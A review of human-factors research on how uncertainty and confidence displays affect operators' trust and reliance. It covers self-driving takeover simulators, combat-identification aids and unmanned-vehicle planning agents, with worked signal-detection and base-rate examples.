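Early work with Daedalean, a company that develops machine-learning systems for aircraft, helped shape the Level 1 guidance. Aviation Week's *Daedalean Advances First AI Applications With EASA Project* reports that the work showed that pilots need more insight into a system's output while using it. The article also describes a network that mistook a traffic cone for a helicopter after training on images of a helicopter model whose rotor mount has a similar triangular shape. As with vehicles missing from a classifier's list, a confidence score might not expose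 such a mistake.

EASA's 2026 paper, a short summary for aviation authorities, calls for users to have the information they need to understand a system's outputs and limitations, at a level of detail that suits the situation, but it does not mention confidence displays. It warns that operators may trust a system too much or too little, and that keeping a person "in the loop" is not enough.

A confidence display could help meet those aims, but the developer would have to show that it worked. The paper suggests that authorities ask whether the evidence covers abnormal conditions and edge cases, whether the human role is realistic, and how the operator will detect declining performance after the system enters service. Tests of an icing aid would need to include turbulence, atmospheric waves and approaches on which the aid is confident but wrong, and the pilots would need to be busy flying the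 aircraft during them.

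## Uncertainty displays in automated driving

A driver whose car steers itself may be reading a message and have to make sense of the traffic before acting, whereas a pilot on approach is already flying the aircraft when an icing aid gives advice. An uncertainty display can help by getting the driver to look up in time. The main experiments use simulated self-driving cars that need the driver to resume control (the "takeover") when the automation reaches its limits.

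### Three simulator experiments

Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013), in *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, tested a display with a single symbol. Their participants did other tasks while a highly automated car drove them. In unclear situations, one group saw the symbol (an uncertain face, as Kunze and colleagues describe it) on the instrument panel, and the other group saw no symbol. When the automation failed, the group with the symbol had a longer time to collision, which is the distance to an obstacle divided by the speed at which the car is closing on it. These drivers were also more aware that the system could fail, yet they trusted it more.

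Helldin, Falkman and others tested a finer scale in 2013 with 59 drivers, whose automated car travelled through snow. One group saw the car's uncertainty as a row of seven bars on the instrument panel. According to Kunze and colleagues, these drivers could spend longer on other tasks than drivers without the bars, and still took over faster. But Colley, Speidel and colleagues (2023) note in *Effects of Uncertain Trajectory Prediction Visualization in Highly Automated Vehicles* that the drivers who saw the bars trusted the automation less.

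Kunze and colleagues showed the car's uncertainty as an animated heartbeat with its rate printed beside it, reasoning that people's hearts beat faster under stress. Thirty-four drivers sat in a mock-up of a Land Rover cockpit while the car drove itself along a two-lane motorway at 70 mph for 20 minutes. Half of them saw the heartbeat. Fog changed the visibility between about 1,000 metres and 91 metres. The displayed heartbeat rose from 50 beats a minute in clear air to 140 in the thickest fog, and the panel turned red for half a second at each increase. The researchers told all the drivers to work on a visual search task on a tablet fixed to the centre console.

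The drive included only one takeover. The heartbeat had been at its maximum for 40 seconds when an alert signalled the driver to take control. A stopped car was 7 seconds ahead, and another vehicle was passing on the right. At 70 mph, 7 seconds is about 220 metres, so the fog still hid the stopped car. A driver who kept that speed would first see it less than 3 seconds before hitting it.

The shortest time to collision averaged 2.77 seconds for drivers with the heartbeat and 1.64 seconds for those without it. At 70 mph, those times correspond to gaps of about 87 and 51 metres. Drivers with the heartbeat also swerved less sharply, with a peak sideways acceleration of 1.6 m/s² compared with 2.5 m/s². They didn't touch the controls significantly sooner (2.1 seconds after the alert, compared with 2.4), so most of the advantage probably came from knowing what to do. When the researchers froze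 the simulation midway through the drive, blanked the screens and asked about the surrounding traffic, drivers with the heartbeat gave more correct answers. The sample was small, with one takeover from each of 34 people, so the true difference in time to collision could be much smaller or larger than 1.1 seconds.

Drivers' trust ratings varied with visibility only if they had the heartbeat display, even though the others could have seen the fog through the windscreen. When the fog thickened before the takeover, drivers with the display increased the share of time they spent looking at the road by 22 percentage points and cut their time on the tablet by about as much. Drivers without it did not significantly change how they divided their attention.

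Participants with the heartbeat display spent 12% of their time before the takeover on it, or about 7 seconds in every minute. They reported significantly more effort than the other group, and particularly disliked having to keep checking for changes. They also solved fewer search problems, even when the displayed heartbeat was at its slowest. They did not report significantly more frustration, and their heart rates did not rise when the displayed heartbeat sped up.

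### Why Helldin's drivers could look away

Drivers used the information differently in the two experiments. The bars seem to have freed them for other tasks, while the heartbeat left them less time for those tasks. Several differences between the experiments could explain this.

The heartbeat may be harder to read than the row of bars, which a driver can take in at a glance. At 50 beats a minute, the beats are 1.2 seconds apart, so a driver watching the animation needs at least that long to judge its speed. The printed number is quicker to read, but the driver may keep watching the animation anyway. The format is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, because both displays were on the instrument panel and a driver would have to keep checking either one for changes.

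The drivers' other task probably mattered too. Kunze and colleagues gave their drivers a visual task on a tablet and measured how fast they worked. Drivers without the heartbeat display solved problems at about the same rate in thick fog as in clear air, which suggests that they were already absorbed in the task and that a display could only distract them from it. Drivers who would otherwise have watched a snowy road had more time to gain, because the bars could show them when they could look elsewhere. If so, the same display would give cautious drivers more time for the other task but interrupt drivers already absorbed in it, which fits both results.

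Drivers' experience of failures may also have differed between the studies. Kunze and colleagues contrast their single takeover with the several takeovers in closely related work. A driver who has seen several failures, each after the bars dropped, has a reason to relax when the bars are high. The heartbeat group had practised emergency manoeuvres for 30 to 40 minutes beforehand, but the main drive gave them little chance to learn that a slow heartbeat meant safety.

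The mix of good and bad conditions is a weaker explanation, because the heartbeat group did less of the search task even in the clearest air. A useful display should free drivers' attention when the automation's confidence is high and draw it back when confidence falls, so a drive in mostly good conditions would leave more time for other tasks.

The nature of the other task seems the most likely explanation, with the display format also contributing. An experiment could separate the two effects by showing some drivers bars and others a heartbeat, and letting half of each group choose how much to do on the tablet.

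### Light, colour and vibration

A signal that drivers can notice without looking straight at it should take less attention. Kunze and colleagues cite an earlier study in which drivers who monitored a visual uncertainty display for a long time missed changes in it. Their next design, as Colley and colleagues describe it, used a strip of light and a vibrating seat, which let drivers keep their eyes on the road. When the researchers compared it with the heartbeat display in a simulator, drivers put less effort into monitoring the new design, and the benefits for trust and driving remained. This suggests that much of the extra effort came from the heartbeat's form and position, more than from the information it carried.

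In *Design Guidelines for Reliability Communication in Autonomous Vehicles*, Faltaous, Baumann and colleagues (2018) put a half-metre strip of lights directly above the tablet that their 20 participants were using, so that participants could see both at once. The lights ranged from red for low reliability to green for high. In interviews, all 20 said that an automated car should show its users how reliable it is, and 70% wanted this in risky situations. The researchers report these opinions rather than how well people intervened, so the experiment supports the idea of such a strip more than its effectiveness.

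Augmented reality, which draws graphics over the driver's view of the road, could show which part of the driving is uncertain. In *Augmented Reality Displays for Communicating Uncertainty Information in Automated Driving*, Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues (2018) designed one overlay for steering and another for braking and acceleration. They asked 46 people to rank three versions of each design by urgency. Some designs varied in colour, others in size, sharpness, transparency or movement.

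People agreed most on the order of hues, which ran from blue through purple to red. On a scale where 1 means that everyone chose the same order, hue scored 0.96 for steering and 0.99 for speed. People also preferred hue, giving it about 80 points out of 100, while the runner-up, transparency, got 68 for steering and 59 for speed. Flashing did well on both measures.

People viewing the driving scenes ordered some designs in the opposite direction from map readers. A blurred symbol on a map suggests a vague position, but people tended to treat sharper and more saturated overlays in the driving scenes as more urgent. A designer who followed map conventions and blurred the overlay as the car became less certain might therefore make a dangerous moment seem less urgent.

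The researchers asked about urgency because people in pilot tests had struggled with the terms "uncertainty" and "reliability". The results therefore show which colours look urgent, but not whether drivers would read them as signalling a chance of failure. People also saw the three versions side by side on a monitor, whereas a driver would see one at a time.

Vibration leaves the driver's eyes free. In *Feeling Uncertain* (Driessen, 2019), 14 people wore a belt with 16 small motors while driving a simulated car by hand at 120 km/h. When another vehicle was within 9 seconds of a collision, the belt vibrated on the side facing its lane, and more strongly as the time to collision decreased. If the system could detect a vehicle ahead but not which lane it was in, the vibration swept back and forth across both lanes once a second. The width of the sweep showed the range of possible positions,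 as an ellipse does on a map.

Driessen varied what the driver could see separately from what the machine could detect. In fog, drivers saw only about 33 metres. In a tunnel or in rain, the machine could not detect which lane a vehicle was in if it was more than 33 metres away, but the rain was too light to hinder the driver. The times below are averages of the shortest time to collision with slower vehicles ahead. Drivers rated usefulness from −2 to +2.

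| Conditions | What the belt signalled beyond 33 metres | Shortest time to collision | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog, machine certain | The exact lane | 3.9 s | 1.41 |
| Fog and tunnel, machine uncertain | A sweep across both lanes | 2.59 s | 1.37 |
| Fog and tunnel, machine uncertain | Nothing | 1.24 s | – |
| Light rain, machine uncertain | A sweep across both lanes | – | 0.16 |

In fog, an uncertain signal was much better than no signal, and drivers found it about as useful as an exact one. They also looked at their mirrors more when a vehicle approached from behind. But the comparison with no signal can't show that drivers used the uncertainty itself, because the sweeping signal also told them earlier that something was ahead. A plain buzz with that meaning might have helped as much. One driver said it was impossible to tell whether the belt was expressing uncertainty on purpose.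 Another would have liked a belt in a real car but would "probably be tempted to drive faster", which could offset some of the added safety.

### Ratings from passengers

In another group of studies, participants watch videos of an automated ride and say what they think of it. They can't take over, so the results concern how passengers feel about the car and what they believe it can do.

Colley and colleagues displayed an automated car's planned path and the paths it predicted for other vehicles. In their first online study, 280 people each watched one two-minute simulated ride. The paths were single lines, double lines or widening cones, and some changed colour or faded to show growing uncertainty. Overall comparisons found no significant differences in trust, perceived safety or mental workload between any of the designs and a ride with no paths. The researchers chose a line that changed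 from blue to red, partly because people understood the system less well when the paths faded and partly because of earlier work on colour.

The second study used real footage and real prediction software. Of the 238 participants, those who saw the car's planned path rated their trust at 3.71 out of 5, compared with 3.41 for those who didn't. The paper's summary also states that showing the predicted paths of other vehicles made people feel safer, but the paper's test results for perceived safety were not statistically significant.

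Showing the predicted paths of other vehicles raised people's ratings of how well the car drove, although its steering and braking were the same in every version of the video. People who saw no paths gave its steering 5.14 out of 7, and people who saw the paths gave it 6.03. Ratings of its braking and acceleration rose from 4.88 to 5.62. The researchers had driven the car by hand to leave more computing power for recording, so the video didn't show how well the software could drive.

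The display also left out part of the uncertainty. The software predicted six possible paths for each vehicle, but the researchers drew only the most likely one to avoid clutter. If a car ahead might turn left or go straight, a single line that turns redder with distance doesn't show both possibilities. Some participants were surprised at how good the predictions were, though the software had a miss rate of 0.63 on a public benchmark, where a miss means the predicted end point was too far from the true one.

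In *Longitudinal effects of visualizing uncertainty of situation detection and prediction*, Jansen, Colley and colleagues (2025) studied what happens as people get used to an overlay. Fifty people watched six eight-minute videos of city driving, one each morning and evening for three days. Software coloured the vehicles, pedestrians and signs it detected, and put an icon over each pedestrian to show whether they were likely to cross. The display contained no percentages, but viewers could see the system's limits from its mistakes, such as a badly fitting outline or an icon that kept changing.

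Average trust rose from 3.43 out of 5 on the first day to 3.92 on the third, and people also felt safer. Every participant saw the overlays, so the rise could have come from watching six rides without an accident. Jansen and colleagues argue that the overlays help people form realistic expectations, but a rise in trust can't show this without a measure of how trustworthy the car was.

The written comments suggest that people noticed the errors. Of the 25 people who commented, ten described mistakes in the overlays, including a statue marked as a person and people missed at a bus stop. Nine complained of clutter or flicker. A flickering icon shows that the software keeps changing its prediction about a pedestrian, but viewers found it distracting and some found it worrying. Smoothing the icon would make it more comfortable to watch but would hide that uncertainty, so a steady "unsure" sign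 might be better.

Ratings like these can help a designer choose a display that passengers will accept, but they are poor evidence about takeovers. Kunze and colleagues' drivers disliked checking the heartbeat display but performed better with it, while passengers in the second online study rated the car more highly even though its driving hadn't changed.

### Visible fog and hidden faults

Kunze and colleagues set the displayed heartbeat directly from the visibility in the simulation, not from a machine's estimate of its own errors, so it was accurate by design. Fog is a realistic cause of low confidence because its droplets scatter the pulses from a car's laser sensors. But automation can also fail because of a misaligned sensor, an outdated map or an obstacle missing from the training images. In those cases, a driver looking through the windscreen may see nothing wrong.

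Part of the benefit should carry over to hidden faults. The uninformed drivers faced the same fog and barely reacted to it, so the heartbeat did more than repeat what drivers already knew. If the heartbeat rose because of such a fault, it would probably still make drivers look up.

After first looking up, drivers might respond differently in fog than on a clear road. In fog, the glance confirms the warning, and the driver knows to slow down and look for obstacles. On a clear road, the glance seems to contradict the warning. Jansen and colleagues cite research by Woide and others, who found that information from an automated car has to be verifiable to be effective. A driver who looks up several times and sees an empty road may stop looking up. Separate signals for steering and speed, like those in the augmented-reality designs, would at least show the driver what to watch.

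Driessen's rain condition comes closest to a hidden fault, since the machine was uncertain while the driver could see well. Drivers rated the belt neutrally there, compared with clearly positive ratings in fog. However, they were steering by hand and lost little by ignoring the machine. The same signal would matter far more in an automated car, where the uncertain machine does the steering. Driessen considers silencing the machine when the driver seems confident, but points out that silence could then mean either that there is no danger or that a warning has been withheld.

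Faltaous and colleagues varied the display independently of the automation's real failures. For long stretches, the automation handled 70% of overtaking situations correctly whether the lights were reddish or greenish. Most participants (90%) noticed no difference in the car's performance, yet they said they trusted it more when the lights were reddish, which indicated low reliability. The paper doesn't explain why. Participants may have taken the red as a sign of honesty or misread the scale.

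A larger problem is that the machine's confidence might not fall at all. A detector can miss an object or, like the US Air Force's recogniser, stay confident while it is mostly wrong. In either case, the heartbeat would stay at 50 until the car was in trouble. Drivers who had learned to use the display well would be most at risk. Helldin's informed drivers spent longer on other tasks, which is safe only if the display gives warning before most failures.

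An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose drivers without a display crash in 10% of takeovers. Drivers with one crash in 5% of takeovers when it has warned them, and in 20% when it has stayed calm and they have looked away. If the display gives warning before a share s of takeovers, their overall crash rate is:

5% × s + 20% × (1 − s)

This equals 10% when s is two-thirds. A display that anticipated less than two-thirds of takeovers would be worse than no display, as the icing aid was when its advice was wrong too often. In Kunze and colleagues' experiment, the heartbeat was at its maximum before the only takeover, so s was 100%. To find out how drivers cope with hidden faults, researchers would need to add takeovers on clear roads, some after the heartbeat has risen and some while it is still at 50.

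## Confidence in target-identification aids

One kind of target-identification aid can give soldiers two answers, one of which means only that the aid received no reply. That answer is ambiguous in the same way as a slow heartbeat on a car's dashboard, which can mean that the road is easy or that the car has failed to detect something.

### What "unknown" means

*Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009), a report on a Canadian defence research project, describes a device that pairs an interrogator on a soldier's rifle with transponders on friendly soldiers' helmets. The interrogator sends a laser signal towards the target. A working transponder decodes the signal and replies, which identifies the wearer as a friend. If there is no reply, the target is "unknown".

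A target labelled "unknown" may be an enemy, a civilian or a friend without a working transponder. The device can't distinguish between them because none of them returns a signal. Suppose a soldier meets 50 enemies and 50 friends, and 40 of the friends have working transponders. The other 60 people are unknown, and 83% of them are hostile. If 100 civilians are also in the street, only 31% of the unknown people are hostile, although the device works equally well. Any confidence figure shown beside "unknown" therefore depends on who is in the area and how many transponders work, and the device can't measure either.

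Blue-force tracking shows the reported positions of friendly forces. Bryant and Smith (2011), in *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification*, found it as effective as identify-friend-foe aids. A ten-second delay in the positions made performance worse whether or not people knew about it. A person can walk about 14 metres in ten seconds, and an operator who knows that a position is old still doesn't know which way the person went.

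### How readily people follow an aid

In *Predicting Misuse and Disuse of Combat Identification Systems*, Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues (2001) asked 91 students to look for camouflaged soldiers in 226 slides of terrain. Some students had an aid that was right about 90%, 75% or 60% of the time. At all three levels, they followed wrong advice more often than they rejected right advice.

*Not all information is equal* (Du, Huang and Yang, 2019) describes a related experiment from 2002 in which people viewed 200 slides with help from a machine or a person. Half of them then learned how many errors their helper had made. Those who learned this rated the helper more favourably, whether it was a machine or a person. The higher ratings are an improvement only if people had previously rated the helper too low, and they may not benefit people who already follow too much wrong advice.

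*The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability on Infantry* reports another experiment, in which twelve soldiers used an identification aid on an M16A2 rifle. The aid was either 100% or 60% reliable. Its reliability and the clarity of the soldiers' view both affected how many friendly targets they engaged, and the effect of each depended on the other. Neither significantly affected how many enemies they missed. The aid caused no practical increase in reaction time, so a check before firing need not slow a soldier much.

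### Measuring reliance after an "unknown" reply

People can see the target as well as the aid's "unknown" reply, so counting how often they shoot after that reply doesn't show whether they relied on it. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) addressed this problem with signal detection theory in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*. The theory separates sensitivity, which is how well a person tells enemies from friends, from response bias, which is how much evidence the person requires before shooting. Researchers calculate both from the share of enemies and the share of friends that the person shoots at.

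The best response bias depends on what "unknown" means and on the costs F and M, for a wrongful engagement and a missed enemy:

best cutoff = (chance the target is not hostile ÷ chance it is hostile) × (F ÷ M)

The cutoff is a likelihood ratio. At a cutoff of 2, the soldier should shoot only if the target's appearance is at least twice as common among enemies as among others. A lower cutoff means shooting more readily.

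Suppose the aid marks some people "unknown", and a soldier engages 84% of the enemies among them and 50% of the others. Under the theory's usual assumptions, this soldier's cutoff is 0.61. The table shows what someone with equally good eyesight should do in three situations.

| Chance that "unknown" means hostile | F ÷ M | Best cutoff | Enemies engaged | Others engaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1 | 0.67 | 82% | 46% |
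| 80% | 1 | 0.25 | 97% | 81% |
| 80% | 9 | 2.25 | 38% | 9% |

The soldier relies slightly too much on the aid in the first situation and too little in the second. In the third, the soldier shoots far too readily. "Appropriate reliance" in an experiment therefore depends on how heavily the researchers weigh each kind of mistake. If they weigh both equally, they can score a soldier who spares people who aren't enemies as relying too little on the aid.

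*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) describes a related measure for aids that either sound an alarm or stay silent. The measure is the gap between the person's cutoff after an alarm and their cutoff after silence. The gap is zero for someone who ignores the aid, and a larger gap means the aid has more influence. The paper also treats the gap as a measure of trust, although reliance can change when trust does not.

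### Belief, trust and reliance

Wang and colleagues had 24 participants use a simulated aid to distinguish friends from enemies. The aid was always right when it identified a friend, but its "unknown" reply was ambiguous. The researchers told half of the participants how reliable the aid was. According to Bryant, people had difficulty estimating the aid's reliability on their own, and telling them how reliable it was led to appropriate trust and reliance.

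Participants who believed the aid was more reliable tended to trust it more, and those who trusted it more tended to rely on it more, but belief and reliance were not highly correlated. Bryant's explanation matches Lee and See's sequence, in which belief affects reliance through trust.

The correlations fit this explanation but don't prove it. If belief affects reliance only through trust, and belief and reliance each have a correlation of 0.6 with trust, the correlation between belief and reliance will be 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. With 24 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.4 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so a real correlation could easily fail to reach significance. The experiment also varied what people knew about the aid, not how much they trusted it. The effect of telling people the aid's reliability is stronger evidence, because the researchers controlled who received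 that information.

A second experiment in the project changed how people activated the aid and the form of its feedback. These changes affected trust but generally not reliance. Bryant warns that results from a simulated aid may therefore not carry over to a real one. The researchers also concluded that a manually operated aid should acknowledge each activation, because otherwise a soldier who sees no reply may not know whether the aid sent a signal. In a third experiment, people relied on the aid more appropriately when a single graphic combined the identity with its reliability.

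### Which figure to give the operator

Telling operators "the reliability" can mean several things. Du and colleagues give the example of an airport scanner that sounds an alarm for 95% of threats and stays silent for 95% of harmless bags. One bag in a hundred contains a threat. The same scanner then has all of these figures:

| Figure | What it describes | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Overall reliability | Share of all bags the scanner gets right | 95% |
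| Hit rate | Share of threats that set off the alarm | 95% |
| Correct rejection rate | Share of harmless bags that don't | 95% |
| Positive predictive value | Share of alarms that are right | 16% |
| Negative predictive value | Share of silences that are right | Over 99.9% |

An officer who hears the alarm needs to know the 16% figure. Calculating it from the hit and rejection rates requires adjusting for the base rate, which people find hard even when they know the base rate.

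Du and colleagues tested these figures on about 60 university students. In each ten-second trial, the students used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on a crosshair, as if controlling a swarm of drones, and also looked for a person in four photographs. They could see only one task at a time, and switching between them took half a second. If the aid detected a person, a red alert appeared and a synthetic voice said "Danger". Students could report the threat at once or spend time checking the photographs.

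Students who knew the predictive values or the overall reliability relied on the aid more appropriately and scored higher than those who knew the hit and rejection rates. The researchers suggest that the type of statistic may also explain why earlier experiments disagreed. For example, people seemed to gain nothing from knowing an aid's hit rate in a monitoring task, but chose a better strategy when they knew how accurate the target recognition on four unmanned aircraft was overall. This can't explain the result of a sonar experiment by Fletcher and others, in which rings showed how likely each signal was to be a target, yet people became no better at separating targets from noise.

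Overall reliability can also mislead operators when threats are rare. In the airport example it is 95%, which is as misleading about an alarm as the hit rate. It is a useful guide only if alerts and silences are about equally trustworthy. A soldier using the rifle aid needs to know how often an "unknown" person in this area turns out to be hostile, which can't be worked out from the share of friends that the device recognises alone.

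Du and colleagues say that the officer needs to check only 16 of every 100 bags that set off the alarm, but picking out those 16 would require a confidence score that distinguishes between alarms.

### Soldiers with a changing threat estimate

Gardony and colleagues gave 36 US soldiers (average age 23) an estimate that changed for each target, using the bar and the row of dots described earlier. Each soldier used the box alone, the bar and the dots in separate blocks of trials, in varying order.

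The approaching figure started 50 or 75 metres away in an urban corridor, and its camouflage was friendly, enemy or a blend of the two. Soldiers also had to watch nearby windows for a civilian, and the aid sometimes put a box around one by mistake. To encourage quick decisions, the game showed a running score, and in 0.5% of trials the enemy fired or the friend disappeared before the soldier had decided.

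The displays used an idea from hypothetical outcome plots, which show uncertainty as a series of possible values instead of a fixed range. The displayed value ran from 0 (certainly friendly) to 100 (certainly enemy) and fluctuated more when the aid was less certain. A reader has to average these values to find the aid's estimate. The halfway point may also be hard to interpret, because it means the aid cannot distinguish friend from enemy, but a half-full bar can look like a moderate threat.

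The researchers excluded seven soldiers, some because of discomfort or very poor performance and three because eye tracking suggested drowsiness. The remaining 29 misidentified 48% of figures in the most evenly blended camouflage, 30% of those in the intermediate blends and 27% of those in unmixed camouflage. They misidentified 40% of figures that started far away and 30% of those that started nearer.

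With unmixed camouflage, soldiers followed a cautious default rule. They answered "enemy" only 34% of the time, and those answers were wrong less often than their "friendly" ones. For near figures, the rule held with all three displays:

| Display | "Enemy" answers wrong, near | "Friendly" answers wrong, near | "Enemy" answers wrong, far | "Friendly" answers wrong, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box only | 10% | 34% | 18% | 38% |
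| Bar | 10% | 27% | 39% (doubtful figure) | 39% |
| Dots | 5% | 28% | 33% | 37% |

The rule seemed to disappear for far figures when soldiers had the bar or dots, which the researchers attributed to greater trust in the aid. Trusting the aid more at a distance would make sense if it was more accurate than the soldiers there, but its estimates were also least accurate for far figures.

The evidence for a change is weaker than it looks in the table. With the box alone, the gap between the two kinds of error for far figures was 19 points in the cautious direction, with a 95% interval from 36 points in that direction to 1 point in the other. With the dots, the interval ran from 21 points in the cautious direction to 15 in the other, so the displays may have had little effect. The percentages are also shares of the soldiers' answers, not of the targets, so they don't show what share of friendly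 figures the soldiers called enemies.

The researchers attribute the default rule to military training in avoiding friendly fire. But the rule wasn't evident with blended camouflage, where the risk of mistaking a friend for an enemy was greater. Soldiers answered "enemy" 55% of the time for the intermediate blends. Training that stressed caution should probably have at least as much effect when a uniform is unclear.

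The soldiers' quick answers may have made the displays less useful. They answered in 3.3 seconds on average, compared with 15.7 seconds in an earlier version of the task without the game features. Someone walking briskly covers only about 5 to 7 metres in 3.3 seconds, so most soldiers probably decided before the estimate improved much. A programming error also added a variable delay of about a second for far figures, so the researchers left response times out of their analysis.

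A briefing can also affect these decisions. In Bryant's project, 28 Canadian reservists patrolled a simulated village and decided whether the people they met were hostile. When the briefing warned of a general threat, they reported more hostile contacts. They did not correctly identify significantly more enemies, but they showed a marginal increase in mistaking friends and neutrals for enemies. Displays therefore need testing after both neutral and threatening briefings.

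### Uncertainty on a shared map

Commanders may see an aid's identifications on a shared map without seeing the targets. *Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control System* used military simulation software to move forces across a Tactical Awareness Kit map and paused at decision points to test what users understood. Its results favoured permanent probability labels over hidden ones.

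The paper argues that showing uncertainty will improve military decisions, but its main result is about understanding. A commander could remember every probability on the map and still choose the wrong contact to investigate. Shared maps also create a problem that wouldn't appear in a test with a single user. If several people see the same 80% probability, each may treat the others' agreement as further evidence, although they all got the number from the same aid.

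### Beyond slides and fixed reliability

Experiments with students can show whether people confuse a hit rate with the chance that an alert is right, but not how soldiers' training, rules of engagement or fear of killing someone on their own side affects their use of that number. The students in Du and colleagues' experiment didn't have to tell friends from enemies, because any person in a photograph counted as a threat.

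Still pictures also remove some of the soldier's choices. A real target may turn, take cover or show a weapon, and the soldier can wait, move or call for identification by radio. The figures in Gardony and colleagues' study moved, but they all walked towards the soldier, and the participants had only two answers to choose from.

A fixed reliability of 60% or 90% does not show how an aid's errors are distributed. Real transponder failures may come in groups, for example when a friendly unit has incompatible equipment. A soldier who had learned that most unknown targets were hostile could meet a whole patrol of friends marked "unknown". Researchers could test the effect of grouped failures by having the aid fail for one unit after a long period of reliable performance, with and without a warning that the unit lacks working transponders.

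Bryant's team planned a field evaluation of how soldiers identify targets but couldn't find an exercise that allowed enough experimental control. Organisers were reluctant to alter exercises designed for training. The team considered Bold Quest Plus, held at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida in July 2008, but couldn't directly measure the relevant human performance there. The forward air controllers, whose decisions mattered most, were helping to run the exercise and provided no data.

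## Uncertainty in the plans of unmanned-vehicle agents

A planning agent proposes future actions, such as sending a boat and a drone to search a stretch of coast, whereas a target-identification aid labels something that already exists. The operator has to decide whether to go ahead with the plan. The plan may depend on a vehicle's speed in fog, the fuel it will use and how long the search will take. The agent's display can mark any of these as uncertain or give one confidence figure for the whole plan.

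Several of the main experiments come from IMPACT, a US Department of Defense project in which one operator manages aerial, ground and surface vehicles that defend a coastal base. University students acted as the operator, using simplified displays and six vehicles, two of each kind. For each mission, the agent offered Plan A, its first choice, and Plan B. Students chose one after reading the display and a few intelligence messages.

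The researchers based the displays on a model of "transparency", their term for how much a display reveals about an agent. The first level covers the agent's goals and proposed actions, the second covers its reasons, and the third covers the outcomes it predicts and its uncertainty about them. An experiment that adds the whole third level at once therefore can't show which of the two made a difference.

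### Uncertainty added to reasons

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado et al., 2016), each participant completed three blocks of eight missions, with a different display in each block. Plan A was the wrong choice in three missions per block because the agent lacked some information, such as a change in the commander's intent. A participant who always accepted Plan A would have been right 62.5% of the time.

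The basic display showed only the plans. The second added the agent's reasons, such as the vehicles' speed and sensor coverage, in text and in a pie chart. The fullest display also marked part of the forecast as uncertain, without giving a probability that the plan would succeed. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency* (Bhaskara, 2017) lists the additions as a semi-transparent wedge in the pie chart, a semi-transparent vehicle icon and a line of text such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed".

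When Plan A was right, participants accepted it in about 76% of missions with the basic display, 87% when they saw the reasons, and 89% when they also saw the uncertainty. With five such missions per block, the 2-point difference between the last two displays equals one extra correct acceptance for every ten participants. Participants also rejected wrong plans more often when they saw the reasons, and most often when they also saw the uncertainty. Response times and workload did not rise significantly.

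The fullest display did raise participants' trust in the agent's ability to suggest plans and make decisions. Showing uncertainty therefore seems to have changed their opinion of the agent more than it changed their choices.

The source of the agent's errors may explain why. The display could mark the effect of fog on speed as uncertain, but not a change of orders that had never reached the agent. The agent's reasons could still help in that case, because a participant who read that the commander now cared most about sensor coverage could see that the agent had chosen Plan A for its speed.

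### Uncertainty added to predictions

A follow-up experiment led by Kimberly Stowers tested the display of predictions and uncertainty separately. One display gave the plans and reasons, a second added predicted outcomes, and a third added uncertainty. The researchers also redesigned the screen, as Cha, Barnes and Chen (2019) describe in *Visualization Techniques for Transparent Human‒Agent Interface Designs*. Participants saw a circle for each plan on shared scales for time, coverage, fuel and vehicle capability, instead of comparing one pie chart with another below it. A hollow circle marked an uncertain value. Text explained what was unknown and what the agent had assumed, for example that a search of uncertain length would be short.

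Participants accepted right plans and rejected wrong ones most often with the full display, and significantly more often than with reasons alone. The full display adds predictions as well as uncertainty, so the predictions may account for part of the improvement. Participants also took significantly longer to decide with the full display than with reasons alone, though they didn't report a higher workload.

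Participants trusted the agent's analysis most when the display included uncertainty, but they trusted its suggestions most when the display gave predictions without uncertainty. They may have taken the stated uncertainty as a sign of careful analysis and also as a reason to doubt the suggestions. They found the display with predictions but no uncertainty the most usable, and the display with uncertainty the least usable.

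*Intelligent Agent Transparency: The Design and Evaluation of an Interface* (2016) reports a similar trade-off from tests that included a focus group. When the interface showed uncertainty, usability appeared to fall, but performance improved and people relied more on key parts of the display.

Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020), in *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, compared a display of vehicle locations and proposed routes with one that added the agent's reasons and another that added both its reasons and uncertainties. With the fuller displays, participants performed better and their trust matched the agent's performance more closely. They took longer to respond but didn't report significantly more workload. These results support giving operators more than a route on a map, but don't show how much showing uncertainty adds once operators have the reasons. The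 follow-up had the same task, overall results and several of the same researchers, so the two reports may not be independent evidence.

The wording of an agent's messages can also change trust. *Effects of Agent Transparency and Communication Framing on Human-Agent Teaming* (Wohleber, Stowers and colleagues, 2017) found that a critical framing improved people's perception of the agent and their trust in it, whatever else the display showed. The effect was strongest when the display revealed little about the agent. Uncertainty statements change a message's wording as well as its content, so an experiment needs to keep the tone constant to isolate the effect of the uncertainty.

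### Confidence without an explanation

The uncertainty text in these displays was partly an explanation, because it showed operators what information the agent lacked. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) tested explanation and confidence separately. In it, 131 students each tried to choose the better of two unmanned vehicles for 200 missions. An aid recommended one vehicle and was right 75% of the time.

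For half of the missions, the screen showed how the aid had scored each vehicle and which conditions, such as rain, it had taken into account. Sixty-seven of the students also saw whether the aid was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. They had learned in training that these terms meant 90% and 60%, which matched the aid's actual accuracy. After every mission, all the students found out whether the aid's advice and their own choice had been right.

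The explanation led students to accept correct advice more often, decide faster, and report less workload and more trust. It did not help them reject wrong advice, although the display contained the evidence they needed. For example, if the aid had overlooked rain, its chart had no rain symbol.

The students who saw the aid's confidence did no better or worse overall than those who didn't, but they did use it. When the aid was only somewhat confident, they accepted correct advice less often, rejected wrong advice more often, took longer and reported more workload. When it was highly confident, the effects were reversed, so the two roughly cancelled out. Low confidence also didn't lead students to make better use of the explanation.

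Even an ideal operator would gain little from confidence like this. The table shows the best possible results, calculated with signal detection theory, for an operator whose ability to tell right advice from wrong (d′) is assumed to be 1.5.

| What the operator sees | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Decisions that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No confidence | 93% | 51% | 82.5% |
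| "Highly confident" | 99% | 24% | 91.2% |
| "Somewhat confident" | 85% | 68% | 78.1% |
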